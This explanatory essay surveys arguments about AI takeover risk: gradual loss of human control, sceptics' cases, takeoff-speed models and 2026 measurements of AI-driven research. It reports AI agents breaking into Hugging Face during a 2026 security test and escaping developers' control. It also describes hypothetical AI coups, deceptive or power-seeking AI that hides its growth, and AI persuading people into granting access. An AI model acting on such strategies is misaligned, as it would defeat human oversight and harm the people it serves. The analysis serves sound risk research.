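The losses also reinforce each other. People with less income have less political influence, so they are less protected from the next round of replacement. A firm that insists on human decisions is slower and more expensive than its rivals, and a country that insists on them worries about falling behind its enemies. The overall result can come about without anyone wanting it, because each step can make sense for whoever takes it.

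However, authors mean different things by a gradual loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines it as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until some critical event causes a catastrophe, and traces one path from lost jobs to people who can't afford to live. Such a collapse is an AI takeover only if AI systems end up in lasting control. Kulveit and his co-authors describe an outcome closer to a takeover, in which the economy and the state go on working but people no longer control them.

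### Why the three assumptions matter less here

A slow loss of control requires AI that is good and cheap enough to replace people in most roles, but that AI could take decades to spread, so a fast takeoff isn't necessary. A very fast takeoff might even leave no time for a slow loss of control, because something more abrupt would happen first. Speed still matters somewhat, because it affects how much time people have to notice and respond.

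A gradual loss of control also doesn't require anyone to have a decisive advantage. When many companies and countries are similarly strong, each has more reason to fear falling behind, and they find it harder to all agree to slow down. Someone who becomes convinced that no single actor could ever dominate the world should lower their estimate of the risk of a sudden seizure of power, but might slightly raise their estimate of the risk of a gradual loss of control.

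The physical gap matters mainly because it affects how soon robots can replace manual workers. This route requires no new weapon, but employers and governments still need human workers as long as machines can't do most manual work. A large gap could therefore delay this route by many years, but it would do less to prevent it, since factories can keep building ordinary machines as long as people keep buying them.

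A person who changes their mind about all three assumptions may therefore greatly revise the product of the four factors but barely change the probability they add for slow loss of control. That probability depends much more on whether people can keep control of institutions that no longer depend on them.

### Ownership and AI advisers

Davidson, who built the takeoff model, disputes this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He agrees that people may stop earning wages, but argues that they will still own the machines, the companies and the land. All income goes to these human owners unless AI systems earn wages, which governments can tax. Suppose AI earns 40 percent of all income and people's property earns the other 60. Taxing half of the AI's wages and giving the money to people would raise the human share to 80 percent. Since people would then have most of the money, they would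 also have most of the say over what AI produces, including culture.

Davidson admits that this income would go to rather few people. He expects power to concentrate in a small group of owners, executives and officials, not to be lost by everybody. That might be little comfort to most people, but it isn't an AI takeover, because humans are still in control. Davidson finds it hard to see how the people at the top would lose power too if their AI is aligned. He guesses that everyone losing control even though alignment succeeds technically is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

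Defenders of the gradual route answer that owning something doesn't guarantee control of it. Most shareholders know little about what their companies do, and if the economy changes rapidly, today's shareholders may own a shrinking part of it. The critics reply that companies already act broadly in the interest of shareholders who barely monitor them. That is a fair description of companies today, but people run these companies and courts can punish them. The two sides disagree about whether it would stay true after AI had taken over the management, the auditing and most of the legal work.

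Davidson's other main point is that leaders could ask truthful AI assistants for advice. The assistants would warn them that they were about to lose control, and the few dozen people who run the leading countries and companies ought to be able to agree on a way out. Kulveit takes up a version of this idea in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*. He asks readers to imagine that individuals hold 60 percent of the agency in the world, and companies and states 20 percent each. Companies and states will get AI too, so giving every person a loyal AI doesn't necessarily increase individuals' share. If AI made individuals twice as powerful and companies and states ten times as powerful, individuals' share would fall to about 23 percent, even though each of them had an excellent adviser.

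The numbers are only an illustration, and they are calculated as if no humans controlled companies and states. If shareholders and ministers use their own AI to stay in charge, part of that 77 percent still belongs to people. The outcome also depends on what "aligned" means. An AI might do what its developer approves of and still help a company win a race that leaves everybody worse off. An AI aligned with the considered wishes of humanity as a whole presumably wouldn't, but that is a far higher standard, and people who say alignment might be solved often mean the lower one.

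Davidson doubts that AI would stay between well aligned and badly misaligned for long. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment for years while humans gradually lost control. If these systems were fairly well aligned, they should make progress and become better aligned, and if they were badly misaligned, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI. Still, he found a stronger version of the argument more convincing than he had expected. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete for customers, most of whom prefer flattering assistants even though truthful ones are available. People adopt beliefs that justify giving AI more resources, and those who insist on the truth become a shrinking minority.

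He also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be wise if the AI makes better decisions than people do. If people do so willingly and can still change their minds, this doesn't count as AI gaining control against their wishes.

### Whether people would turn back

A slow process leaves time to respond. Davidson argues that people will understand the problem much better once it has begun, that they can use AI to help, and that if everyone is losing power, everyone has a reason to act. He concludes that much of the work can wait, whereas a sudden takeover might be impossible to resist by the time anyone noticed it.

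The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues on sociological grounds, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow them down. For example, people organise when a technology threatens them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and writers in the American film industry went on strike over AI in 2023. The workers AI threatens now are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects the EU, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which would make a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

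Christiano anticipated some of this. *What failure looks like* describes popular movements for reform that are badly directed because people can't tell what has gone wrong. In its scenario, some states slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent a revolution. This is a serious problem for arguments based on past revolts, because the governments facing them needed human soldiers, who could refuse to fire. Jedlička himself says the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived.

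His examples make a smooth slide into powerlessness look less likely, but people could resist and still not regain control. He predicts conflict between groups that depend on AI and groups harmed by it, and says that the future could branch, reverse or change suddenly. A society that relies on automated systems would be fighting over them, which is close to the kind of crisis in which Christiano expects the bang.

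## The view that takeover is unlikely

Some critics put the chance of an AI takeover far below Christiano's one in five. The most optimistic combination of the three assumptions is that takeoff is slow, nobody gains a decisive advantage, and an AI would need years of physical work to build anything that could defeat humanity, but each critic relies on a different part of this. The economist Robin Hanson, who has argued the case since 2008, even expects economic growth that would look explosive today.

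### Hanson on small improvements

In their 2008 debate, Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented risk and would probably arrive within a century. Yudkowsky argued in *The Weak Inside View* that human thought had driven past progress in computing, so better minds running a million times faster ought to speed it up. Hanson also expected growth to speed up, but he saw less than a 1 percent chance that a single AI, written by hand, would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky gave that more than a 10 percent chance.

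Hanson bases his view on economic history. He counts about four occasions when growth became much faster, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. In *AI risk again* (2023), he predicts another such transition within the next few centuries, most likely because of AI. He expects it to last about ten years and to leave world output doubling every few months, compared with every fifteen years now, he estimates. But he says that when humans, farming and industry arrived, large parts of the existing world grew together, "not one tiny part suddenly exterminating all the rest".

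Hanson thinks one project would struggle to pull away from its rivals because nobody can improve intelligence in just one place. He sees intelligence as skill at many mental tasks, and a system that does them all well probably needs thousands of good parts. Teams that improve a piece of software usually sell it, so their rivals benefit too. A project that keeps its improvements secret gives up this income and still has to innovate faster than everyone else put together. Criticising Bostrom's book in 2014, Hanson imagined somebody in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and pictures a blacksmith forging "an industry" and threatening the town with it. Real industry took thousands of inventions and existed in thousands of places.

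Hanson cites the steady improvement of past technology as evidence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he says that the most-cited papers in any academic field receive a fairly small share of its citations, and that the best locomotives improved mostly in small steps. He grants that the Go program AlphaGo was a jump, but thinks computing had seen similar ones over the previous seventy years. He would change his mind if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or important differences in design between human brains and those of other primates. In the same interview he put human-level AI at least a century away. That looks far too long given the progress since 2019, but his argument about concentration doesn't depend on the date.

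Hanson also thinks the world could tolerate AI seizing control of individual ventures. Managers and political leaders already use their positions to enrich themselves, and some take power in coups. He thinks people could cope if AI made the losses from this behavior two or four times as large. For example, if managers now keep 5 percent of what a firm produces, AI managers might keep 20 percent, but the owners would get the other 80 percent of a fast-growing total. If each venture is a small part of the economy, a coup in one leaves the others intact. He adds that a ten-year transition would give ordinary software testing plenty of time to reveal systems with bad aims.

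In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson puts the chance of a sudden takeover by one self-improving AI at "much less than one percent". He argues that this would require many unlikely things at once. The AI has to find a far faster way to improve itself, the method has to work for almost every task, and the project has to keep it secret. The AI also has to become an agent with its own goals, those goals have to change radically, and its owners have to miss the change. If these six conditions were independent and each had a 40 percent chance, the chance of all six would be 0.4 percent. A reader pointed out that some of them are correlated, since an AI that can improve itself would probably also advance quickly. If the second condition always held when the first did, the combined chance would rise to 1 percent, and further correlations of this kind would raise it more.

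This estimate covers only part of the takeover risk, because it leaves out slow loss of control and takeovers by many AI systems acting together. It rests almost entirely on the difficulty of gaining a decisive advantage, and to a small extent on the chance that people notice trouble in time.

Critics have challenged both of these. Hanson argues that an AI's superintelligence can't explain why its owners missed its early growth, because it wasn't superintelligent then. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Contra Hanson on AI risk* is that developers could miss it anyway, because they don't know what a model can do before or during training, or even for a while afterwards. Another discussion there, *Why not wait on AI risk*, notes that Christiano also doesn't expect progress in big jumps but still worries about AI coups. In Christiano's "bang", many systems fail together. If most ventures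 run copies of the same few models, a coup in one may coincide with coups in the others, which makes the small size of each venture much less reassuring. Hanson's argument is also strongest against a project that starts with a tiny share of the world's resources. A company that already runs a large share of the world's best AI would need to grow much less.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on what happens after somebody invents a new AI method. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. In slides with the same title, Narayanan divides the path from a new method to its effects on society into four stages. In software, for example, large language models are the invention, a code editor built on one is a product, and individuals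 who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. In the last stage, adaptation, people and institutions change how they do things, and software might become extremely personalised.

Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous costs of not modernising. They therefore expect AI to affect the world gradually even if its abilities advance quickly. Some readers found their thesis more convincing after GPT-5 disappointed them, but Narayanan and Kapoor replied that neither the disappointment nor a breakthrough the next day should change anyone's mind. Their thesis is therefore robust to news about new models, but such news also can't do much to test it.

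Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish ability from power. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their essay's claim that talk of "superintelligence" confuses the two. For instance, an AI might understand a bank's software better than any employee, but it can't move the bank's money unless it gets access. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and directing AI to make up a growing share of human work. They think many limits on an AI's power are outside the system, so the AI couldn't remove them by redesigning itself. That's why self-improvement worries them much less than it worries Yudkowsky or Alexander, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario.

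Narayanan and Kapoor say a reader can accept either their case for safety or their case for slow economic change without the other. They argue that risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy AI, which gives companies and governments many chances to intervene. They think people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard or require scientific breakthroughs. In the chain, this mostly lowers *U*, the chance that nobody corrects a misaligned AI in time. Slow adoption and outside limits on power also lower *D* and *B*. Narayanan and Kapoor don't put a probability on takeover.

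The main reply is that AI companies can adopt new models quickly. A hospital has to train staff, satisfy regulators and change its procedures before it can rely on a new system. An AI company can let a new model write code and run experiments as soon as it works, and the people who build the model can also adopt it and adapt to it. The company may therefore give a misaligned model wide access long before the rest of the economy does. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the model would still face limits outside the company, but before it reached those limits it might have helped design its successors and the software meant to control them.

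*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, so gradual effects don't show that AI is like earlier technologies. It also calls the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reads Narayanan as expecting something very much like AGI within a few decades, able to replace people in much of what they do. If that reading is right, the outside limits may weaken as people hand AI the jobs that enforce them, a worry Kulveit and his co-authors share.

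The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of tools, including AI, not their biology. They think a trained team of forecasters with fairly simple software can extract almost all the useful information from the available data. The disagreement matters for takeover because an AI much better at persuasion could get people to give it the access it lacked.

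### Science, weapons and persuasion

A 2022 critique on the Effective Altruism Forum called takeover stories by Yudkowsky and two other writers superficial. Its questions were how an AI would speed up science, build new weapons and get large numbers of people to work for it.

According to the critique, researchers publish over a hundred times as many papers a year as they did seventy years ago, but scientific progress has not clearly accelerated. It suggests that instruments, data and institutions often hold science back more than a shortage of clever people does. AlphaZero is a poor guide to science, because it could learn Go by playing against itself, while a scientist can't learn what a cell does by "researching against itself". The critique makes a similar point about weapons, which take years to test and manufacture.

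An AI without robots would also need people to do its physical work. According to the critique, it probably could not win their loyalty through text and video as Napoleon did in person. It could hire a human frontman, but would then depend on him. It could pay its helpers, but governments could freeze its accounts. If it held territory of its own, other countries could blockade it.

This argument depends mainly on the gap between thinking and building. Its second premise is that people are too hard to manipulate for an AI to get around that gap. The critique gives no estimate of takeover risk. One commenter replied that a society of AIs would think and communicate much faster than human scientists, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI would need fewer experiments. He guessed that getting from human-level AI to swarms of tiny robots would take between a day and five years. He also pointed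 out that people have often ruled through someone else who officially held power, and that an AI that has talked to millions of people has had plenty of practice at persuasion.

The critique is most persuasive about an AI that starts with only an internet connection and has to acquire everything else. It is weaker in a scenario like Christiano's, where the AI wouldn't need to recruit an army or design a new bacterium because people have already handed over factories, offices and weapons to AI.

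### Early AIs that fail in public

A computational physicist who writes as titotal accepts that some AI systems may want to take over but expects them to be bad at it. He pictures AI development as a race between two bullseyes. Developers have to hit "doesn't want to kill or enslave everyone" before they hit "can conquer the planet". This gives four kinds of AI:

| | Can't conquer the world | Can conquer the world |
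|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't want to** | Flawed tool | Friendly superman |
| **Wants to** | Warning shot | Human extinction or enslavement |

He expects AI to stay in the left-hand column for a long time. All people have mental flaws and all complex software has bugs, so he assumes AI will have flaws too, especially at tasks its developers never trained it for. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories without playing any worse. A plan for world conquest also depends on things nobody can calculate in advance, such as exactly how a new mixture of proteins will behave. The AI would have to experiment, and people might notice.

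An AI could wait until it was stronger, but titotal points out that others would be getting stronger as well. If it expects a more powerful rival with different aims, it may attack early and lose. People would then watch for the same plan, spend more on safety and perhaps ban the design. The next AI would face better defences, and safe AI systems could help to stop it. (The programmer Vitalik Buterin and the researcher Matthew Barnett have also argued that takeover is less likely than it seems, because of better defences and the advantages of compromise.)

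This argument rests mostly on the difficulty of gaining a decisive advantage, and partly on the gap between thinking and building. It holds only if takeoff is slow enough for people to learn from one failure before the next attempt. titotal thinks takeover is unlikely but gives no overall estimate. In one illustrative story, he supposes that only one AI in a billion could conquer the world. If developers built a million AIs and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one could do it would be about 0.1 percent. If one in a million could do it instead, that chance would be about 63 percent. The conclusion depends heavily on how rare such AIs are, which nobody knows.

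According to titotal, no single AI could outdo all the specialists around it. One person who agreed with this guessed that the yearly chance of human extinction over the next decade was about one in a million. This figure covers extinction from any cause but excludes takeovers that people survive.

A failed attempt may not lead to lasting correction, however. One commenter objected that if an AI doesn't destroy the world, people will go on to build a more capable one. titotal answered that the failure changes what happens next, and that people win if their defences improve faster than AI does. Another commenter asked why an AI would attack with only a 10 percent chance of success. It might expect hostile AIs to take over soon, which would leave people little time to use the warning, or it might expect safe and powerful AIs to stop it, in which case people were about to be safe anyway. This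 assumes that the AI judges its situation correctly, and an AI with the flaws titotal expects might not. Even then, the warning helps only if people keep acting on it after the alarm has passed.

### Sceptics on the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI systems escaped their developers' control several times and hacked outside organisations. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security test in July. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, later warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

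The Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) blames developers for encouraging the bots' behaviour and then ceasing to pay attention. It cites Michael Vermeer, a security specialist at RAND, who calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because they depend on assumptions nobody can test. In 2025 he and his colleagues studied whether nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate could cause extinction. They couldn't rule it out, but found that all three would require human action and that anyone attempting it would face serious obstacles. This is evidence of a large gap between planning extinction and physically causing it. It is weaker evidence about a takeover that leaves most people alive, and an AI might get the human help it needs by paying or deceiving people.

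Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI is already doing harm but tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. He thinks constant attention to such "fantasies" has made the real problems worse. Even if he is right about 2030, a takeover could come later.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has a more general reason for doubt. Alexander quotes him in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* as saying that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that AI will eventually surpass people if this continues. Both could be right, since a system far more intelligent than any person might still face a large gap between thinking and building.

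The incidents are also a partial test of titotal's argument, although the systems weren't trying to take over the world. They caused alarm, and the Los Angeles Times reports that politicians rushed to propose laws restricting AI research. But people disagree about what the incidents showed. Someone who blames the break-ins on careless developers will want better supervision, while Coxon warns of a danger in the technology itself. A government that responds only with better supervision may prevent the next break-in without making a later takeover any harder.

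## How fast takeoff is likely to be

How long takeoff lasts depends on how much AI must improve to get from human level to far beyond it, and on how fast it improves. The pace is hard to predict because AI adds to the effort of improving AI while the easy improvements run out, and Bostrom's ratio compares these two effects. Takeoff is fast if AI's added effort outweighs the growing difficulty, and may be very slow if it doesn't.

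### Davidson's compute-centric framework

Davidson tried to estimate takeoff speed in his 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020. Better algorithms reduce that amount, so he measures progress in effective compute, which is the number of calculations in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A run that uses ten times as many calculations, with algorithms that are five times as efficient, has fifty times the effective compute.

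His best guess was that training AI to do all cognitive work takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20 percent of it, measured by economic value. If effective compute kept growing at the model's starting pace of 2.5-fold a year, crossing this gap would take ten years. But the pace rises in the model, because investors spend far more once AI is plainly valuable and because AI takes over part of the research. In his simulations, AI's help with research alone cut the time by a factor of about 2.5.

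Davidson's three years for the whole passage were the median of a wide spread. These were his probabilities, on condition that AGI arrives by 2100:

| Takeoff shorter than | Main estimate | If AGI is much cheaper to train | Counting only AI research, from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

The main estimate assumes that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take about $10^{36}$ calculations, and the lower-compute case assumes $10^{31}$. If AGI takes less computation to train, the gap is probably smaller, and AGI would arrive while companies could still increase their spending on training quickly. Takeoff is slower in the figures for AI research because Davidson expected AI to learn that job before most others, so the measured period starts earlier.

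Even the main measure of takeoff time starts well before AI reaches human level. Davidson allowed a further year or less for AI to reach superintelligence, unless people chose to go slower, and that period is the closest to what Bostrom calls takeoff.

The size of the gap between AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive work and AI that can do all of it is mostly a matter of judgement. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, which suggests that a modest increase in scale can make a very large difference. But machines may already do more than 80 percent of the cognitive work that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, and the methods those machines used were nowhere near able to do the rest. If AI's abilities are as uneven, it could reach 20 percent long before it reaches 100.

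Some of the framework's inputs are now out of date. Davidson expected investors to recognize AI's potential around 2034. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later estimated that effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year. At that pace, AI would cross a 10,000-fold gap in under four years even without doing any research itself, though the size of the gap is still a guess. With Epoch's figures, and a guess that the AI of late 2024 could already do 2.5 percent of AI research, the model's date for full automation moves from about 2040 to about 2030, which mainly changes when takeoff starts.

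### How software could speed up its own progress

New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can change its software as soon as it finds an improvement. The fastest takeoff would therefore probably run on existing chips. Davidson has since focused on this possibility, including in a 2025 paper with Daniel Eth. How such a takeoff would unfold depends largely on a single number, *r*.

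Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far, doubles once. Efficiency then doubles whenever cumulative effort grows by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the research goes twice as fast. Compared with the doubling before it, each doubling takes

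$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{(1-r)/r}$$

times as long. If *r* is 2, that is 0.71 times as long. The times shrink so quickly that all later doublings, however many there are, fit with the first into about 3.4 times the length of the first. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress soon slows to a crawl. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so even with a high *r* the process has to stop somewhere.

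Suppose that the first doubling takes four months, and that AI has to get through ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 13 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 23 months |
| 1 | 1 | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 8 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 341 years |

In the long run, *r* = 1 separates explosive progress from progress that fizzles out, as people often assume. Over ten doublings, though, takeoff speed changes only gradually around *r* = 1, so an *r* slightly below 1 can still produce a quick takeoff if the first doubling is quick enough.

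Davidson's 2023 model used an *r* of 1.25, after he halved an estimate of 2.5 based on past progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. It takes efficiency and research effort to have each roughly tripled every year, so its *r* is 1.

Other published growth rates would give very different answers. A 2026 Epoch estimate that includes every part of AI development has efficiency growing tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, *r* would be about 2.1. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at the main stage of training and found growth of 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones, which would make *r* about 0.8 and 0.4 respectively. Almost any row of the table has a published growth rate that would support it.

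All these estimates also come from a period when people did nearly all the research, and *r* may change as AI takes over that work or as the best ideas run out. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even fully automated research might therefore not lead to the intelligence explosion I. J. Good predicted, because research can slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

### Experiments need chips too

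The calculation above assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But researchers have to test their ideas, and AI experiments use a lot of computing power. Epoch estimated that in 2024 only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments and other runs. If the number of chips is fixed, a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

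Economists have a standard formula for inputs that can only partly replace each other. With *L* for research labour and *K* for experimental computing power, both set to 1 at the start,

$$\text{research effort}=\left(wL^{\rho}+(1-w)K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where *w* is the weight on labour. The more negative ρ is, the harder it is to make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. Davidson used −0.5, based on similar cases elsewhere in the economy. If labour and computing power have equal weight, even unlimited AI labour then raises research effort only fourfold. If computing power has a weight of a fifth, the limit is 25-fold. A fourfold speed-up would still be remarkable, but it wouldn't keep growing by itself.

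Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically also reduced the computing power that experiments need. If an experiment needs half as much, a company can run twice as many on the same chips, which raises the limit. This works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of about the same size. If they have to test ideas at nearly the scale of the largest models, and those models keep growing, the savings may disappear.

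Nobody has settled this with data. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, used changes in the relative price of labour and computing power to estimate how well one replaces the other, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an easy way to learn more is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would still be opinions, but they would come from people who have to divide a budget between researchers and computing power.

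A shortage of chips could also hold back the final training run. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic improvements have helped large models much more than small ones. Better algorithms might therefore do little for a company whose training runs had stopped growing. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models simply because companies kept building larger ones. If chips became scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that don't require more chips.

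AI may also be much better at improving some parts of the process than others. Suppose two steps each use half the computing power in training, and AI cuts what one of them uses to almost nothing. Training then needs about half as much computing power, and progress stops until somebody improves the other step. Some gains are also limited from the start. For instance, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows again.

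*Lossy self-improvement* argues more broadly that friction will slow AI progress. Its author expects AI models to become central to their own development, but thinks more of the work will be lost or repeated as a company puts more agents and computing power on a problem. The author therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, but still to destabilise society within a few years.

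### Measurements from 2026

By 2026 AI was doing enough AI research for people to try to measure the feedback directly. Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They ask how much more productive each extra point has to make AI research before progress can keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. The condition is

$$r\times 6.5\times e>1$$

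where *e* is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index. The 6.5 comes from the relationship between computing power and the index, and means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With *r* at 1, *e* has to be above roughly 0.15, or 15 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching between them had made its research 15 percent more productive.

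They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by a little under half, which is less than the required doubling.

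Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, because it is the staff's own impression and covers only tasks that people do. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points is only about 4 percent a point. But the 15 percent threshold is just as uncertain. If *r* were 2.1, as the faster estimate of algorithmic progress implies, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the fourfold gain would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though the twofold gain would not. The conclusion that feedback is still too weak therefore depends on *r* and on how accurate the Anthropic engineers' estimate is.

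In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper also says the gain per point has probably been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is strong evidence that OpenAI finds the work useful, but it doesn't show that productivity rose a hundredfold.

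A more direct approach is to check whether AI progress is speeding up. The policy group IFP reports that Epoch's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, while Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a new, steeper trend. Epoch had found an earlier acceleration, around April 2024, but its index has since risen at a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year. That is fast, but the steady rate counts against the idea that a runaway process had already begun. Companies were also adding staff and chips throughout, so the index alone can't show how much of the progress came from AI's help.

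One might also expect a steady index shortly before full automation. If AI did half of all research tasks instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only twice as fast. At 90 percent it would go ten times as fast, and most of the acceleration would come with the last few tasks. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Even if Claude did that 26 percent instantly, this work would go only about 1.35 times as fast overall. The rise in six months is more striking than the level, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people supervised the work Claude led.

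METR's time horizons measure something closer to independence. A model's horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. IFP cites the older finding that horizons double about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but that was before a correction lowered some recent values. Later estimates by others are around four months. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its measurements are therefore least reliable for the models most relevant to studying the start of takeoff.

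The tasks also tend to have answers that a computer can check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a horizon of years to decades on easily checked software tasks that don't need many new ideas. Progress could be much slower in work where success is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to programming, mathematics and similar fields is more likely in the near term than one across all fields. An AI that improved very quickly at making training cheaper might still lack the research judgement to find its next big idea, or the strategic skill to run a company.

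Some evidence suggests that research judgement is improving too. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. In another Anthropic test, on an open problem in AI safety, its models improved performance by 97 percent and two human researchers improved it by 23 percent, with five to seven days each. Both tests are much closer to real research than a coding benchmark is, but they are small and Anthropic ran them on its own models. Choosing well between two options is also easier than deciding what to work on.

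### When research could become fully automatic

The calculation with *r* begins when AI can do all the research, and forecasts of that date vary widely. The Redwood Research essay puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 percent, up from about 15 percent, and calls the guess unstable. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. In a simple METR forecast, AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

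Fewer people have forecast how automation would change the pace of AI progress. In a small METR study in 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave 8 percent. Those forecasts predate most of the progress described above. They also combine the chance that automation arrives by 2029 with the chance that it speeds up progress, so we can't infer from them how fast takeoff would be once it began. IFP notes that full automation might only keep the current trend going, that progress could run into a shortage of data, and that gains in work with checkable answers might not carry over to messier tasks.

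Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers test takeoff models as rigorously as others test climate and economic models. Such tests would help most with estimating *r* and how far AI labour can replace experiments, since modest changes in either turn a takeoff of one or two years into one of decades. AI companies have the best data on both, but they publish little about how they divide spending between researchers, AI labour and experiments.

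People may also slow the process down. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. IFP points out that even deliberately paced automated research could improve AI much faster than it improves today.

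## How much a slower takeoff lowers the risk

A slower takeoff lowers the risk of AI takeover only if people get better at controlling AI faster than the delay adds danger. An extra year would help a great deal if researchers learned to tell an honest AI from a deceptive one, but it would make a takeover more likely if companies kept running the same risky systems and learned nothing. Every estimate of how much a slowdown helps therefore includes a guess about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured.

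### What time buys and what it costs

The most obvious use of extra time is alignment research. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote *AI 2027*, thinks a few months wouldn't be enough. In a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*), he says he expects that developers will have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and may have to redo some training runs with a different design. Safer designs may also be less efficient. If an AI that reasons in readable text needs ten times as much computing power as one that doesn't, a company racing its rivals can't use the readable design, but a company with a few years to spare might.

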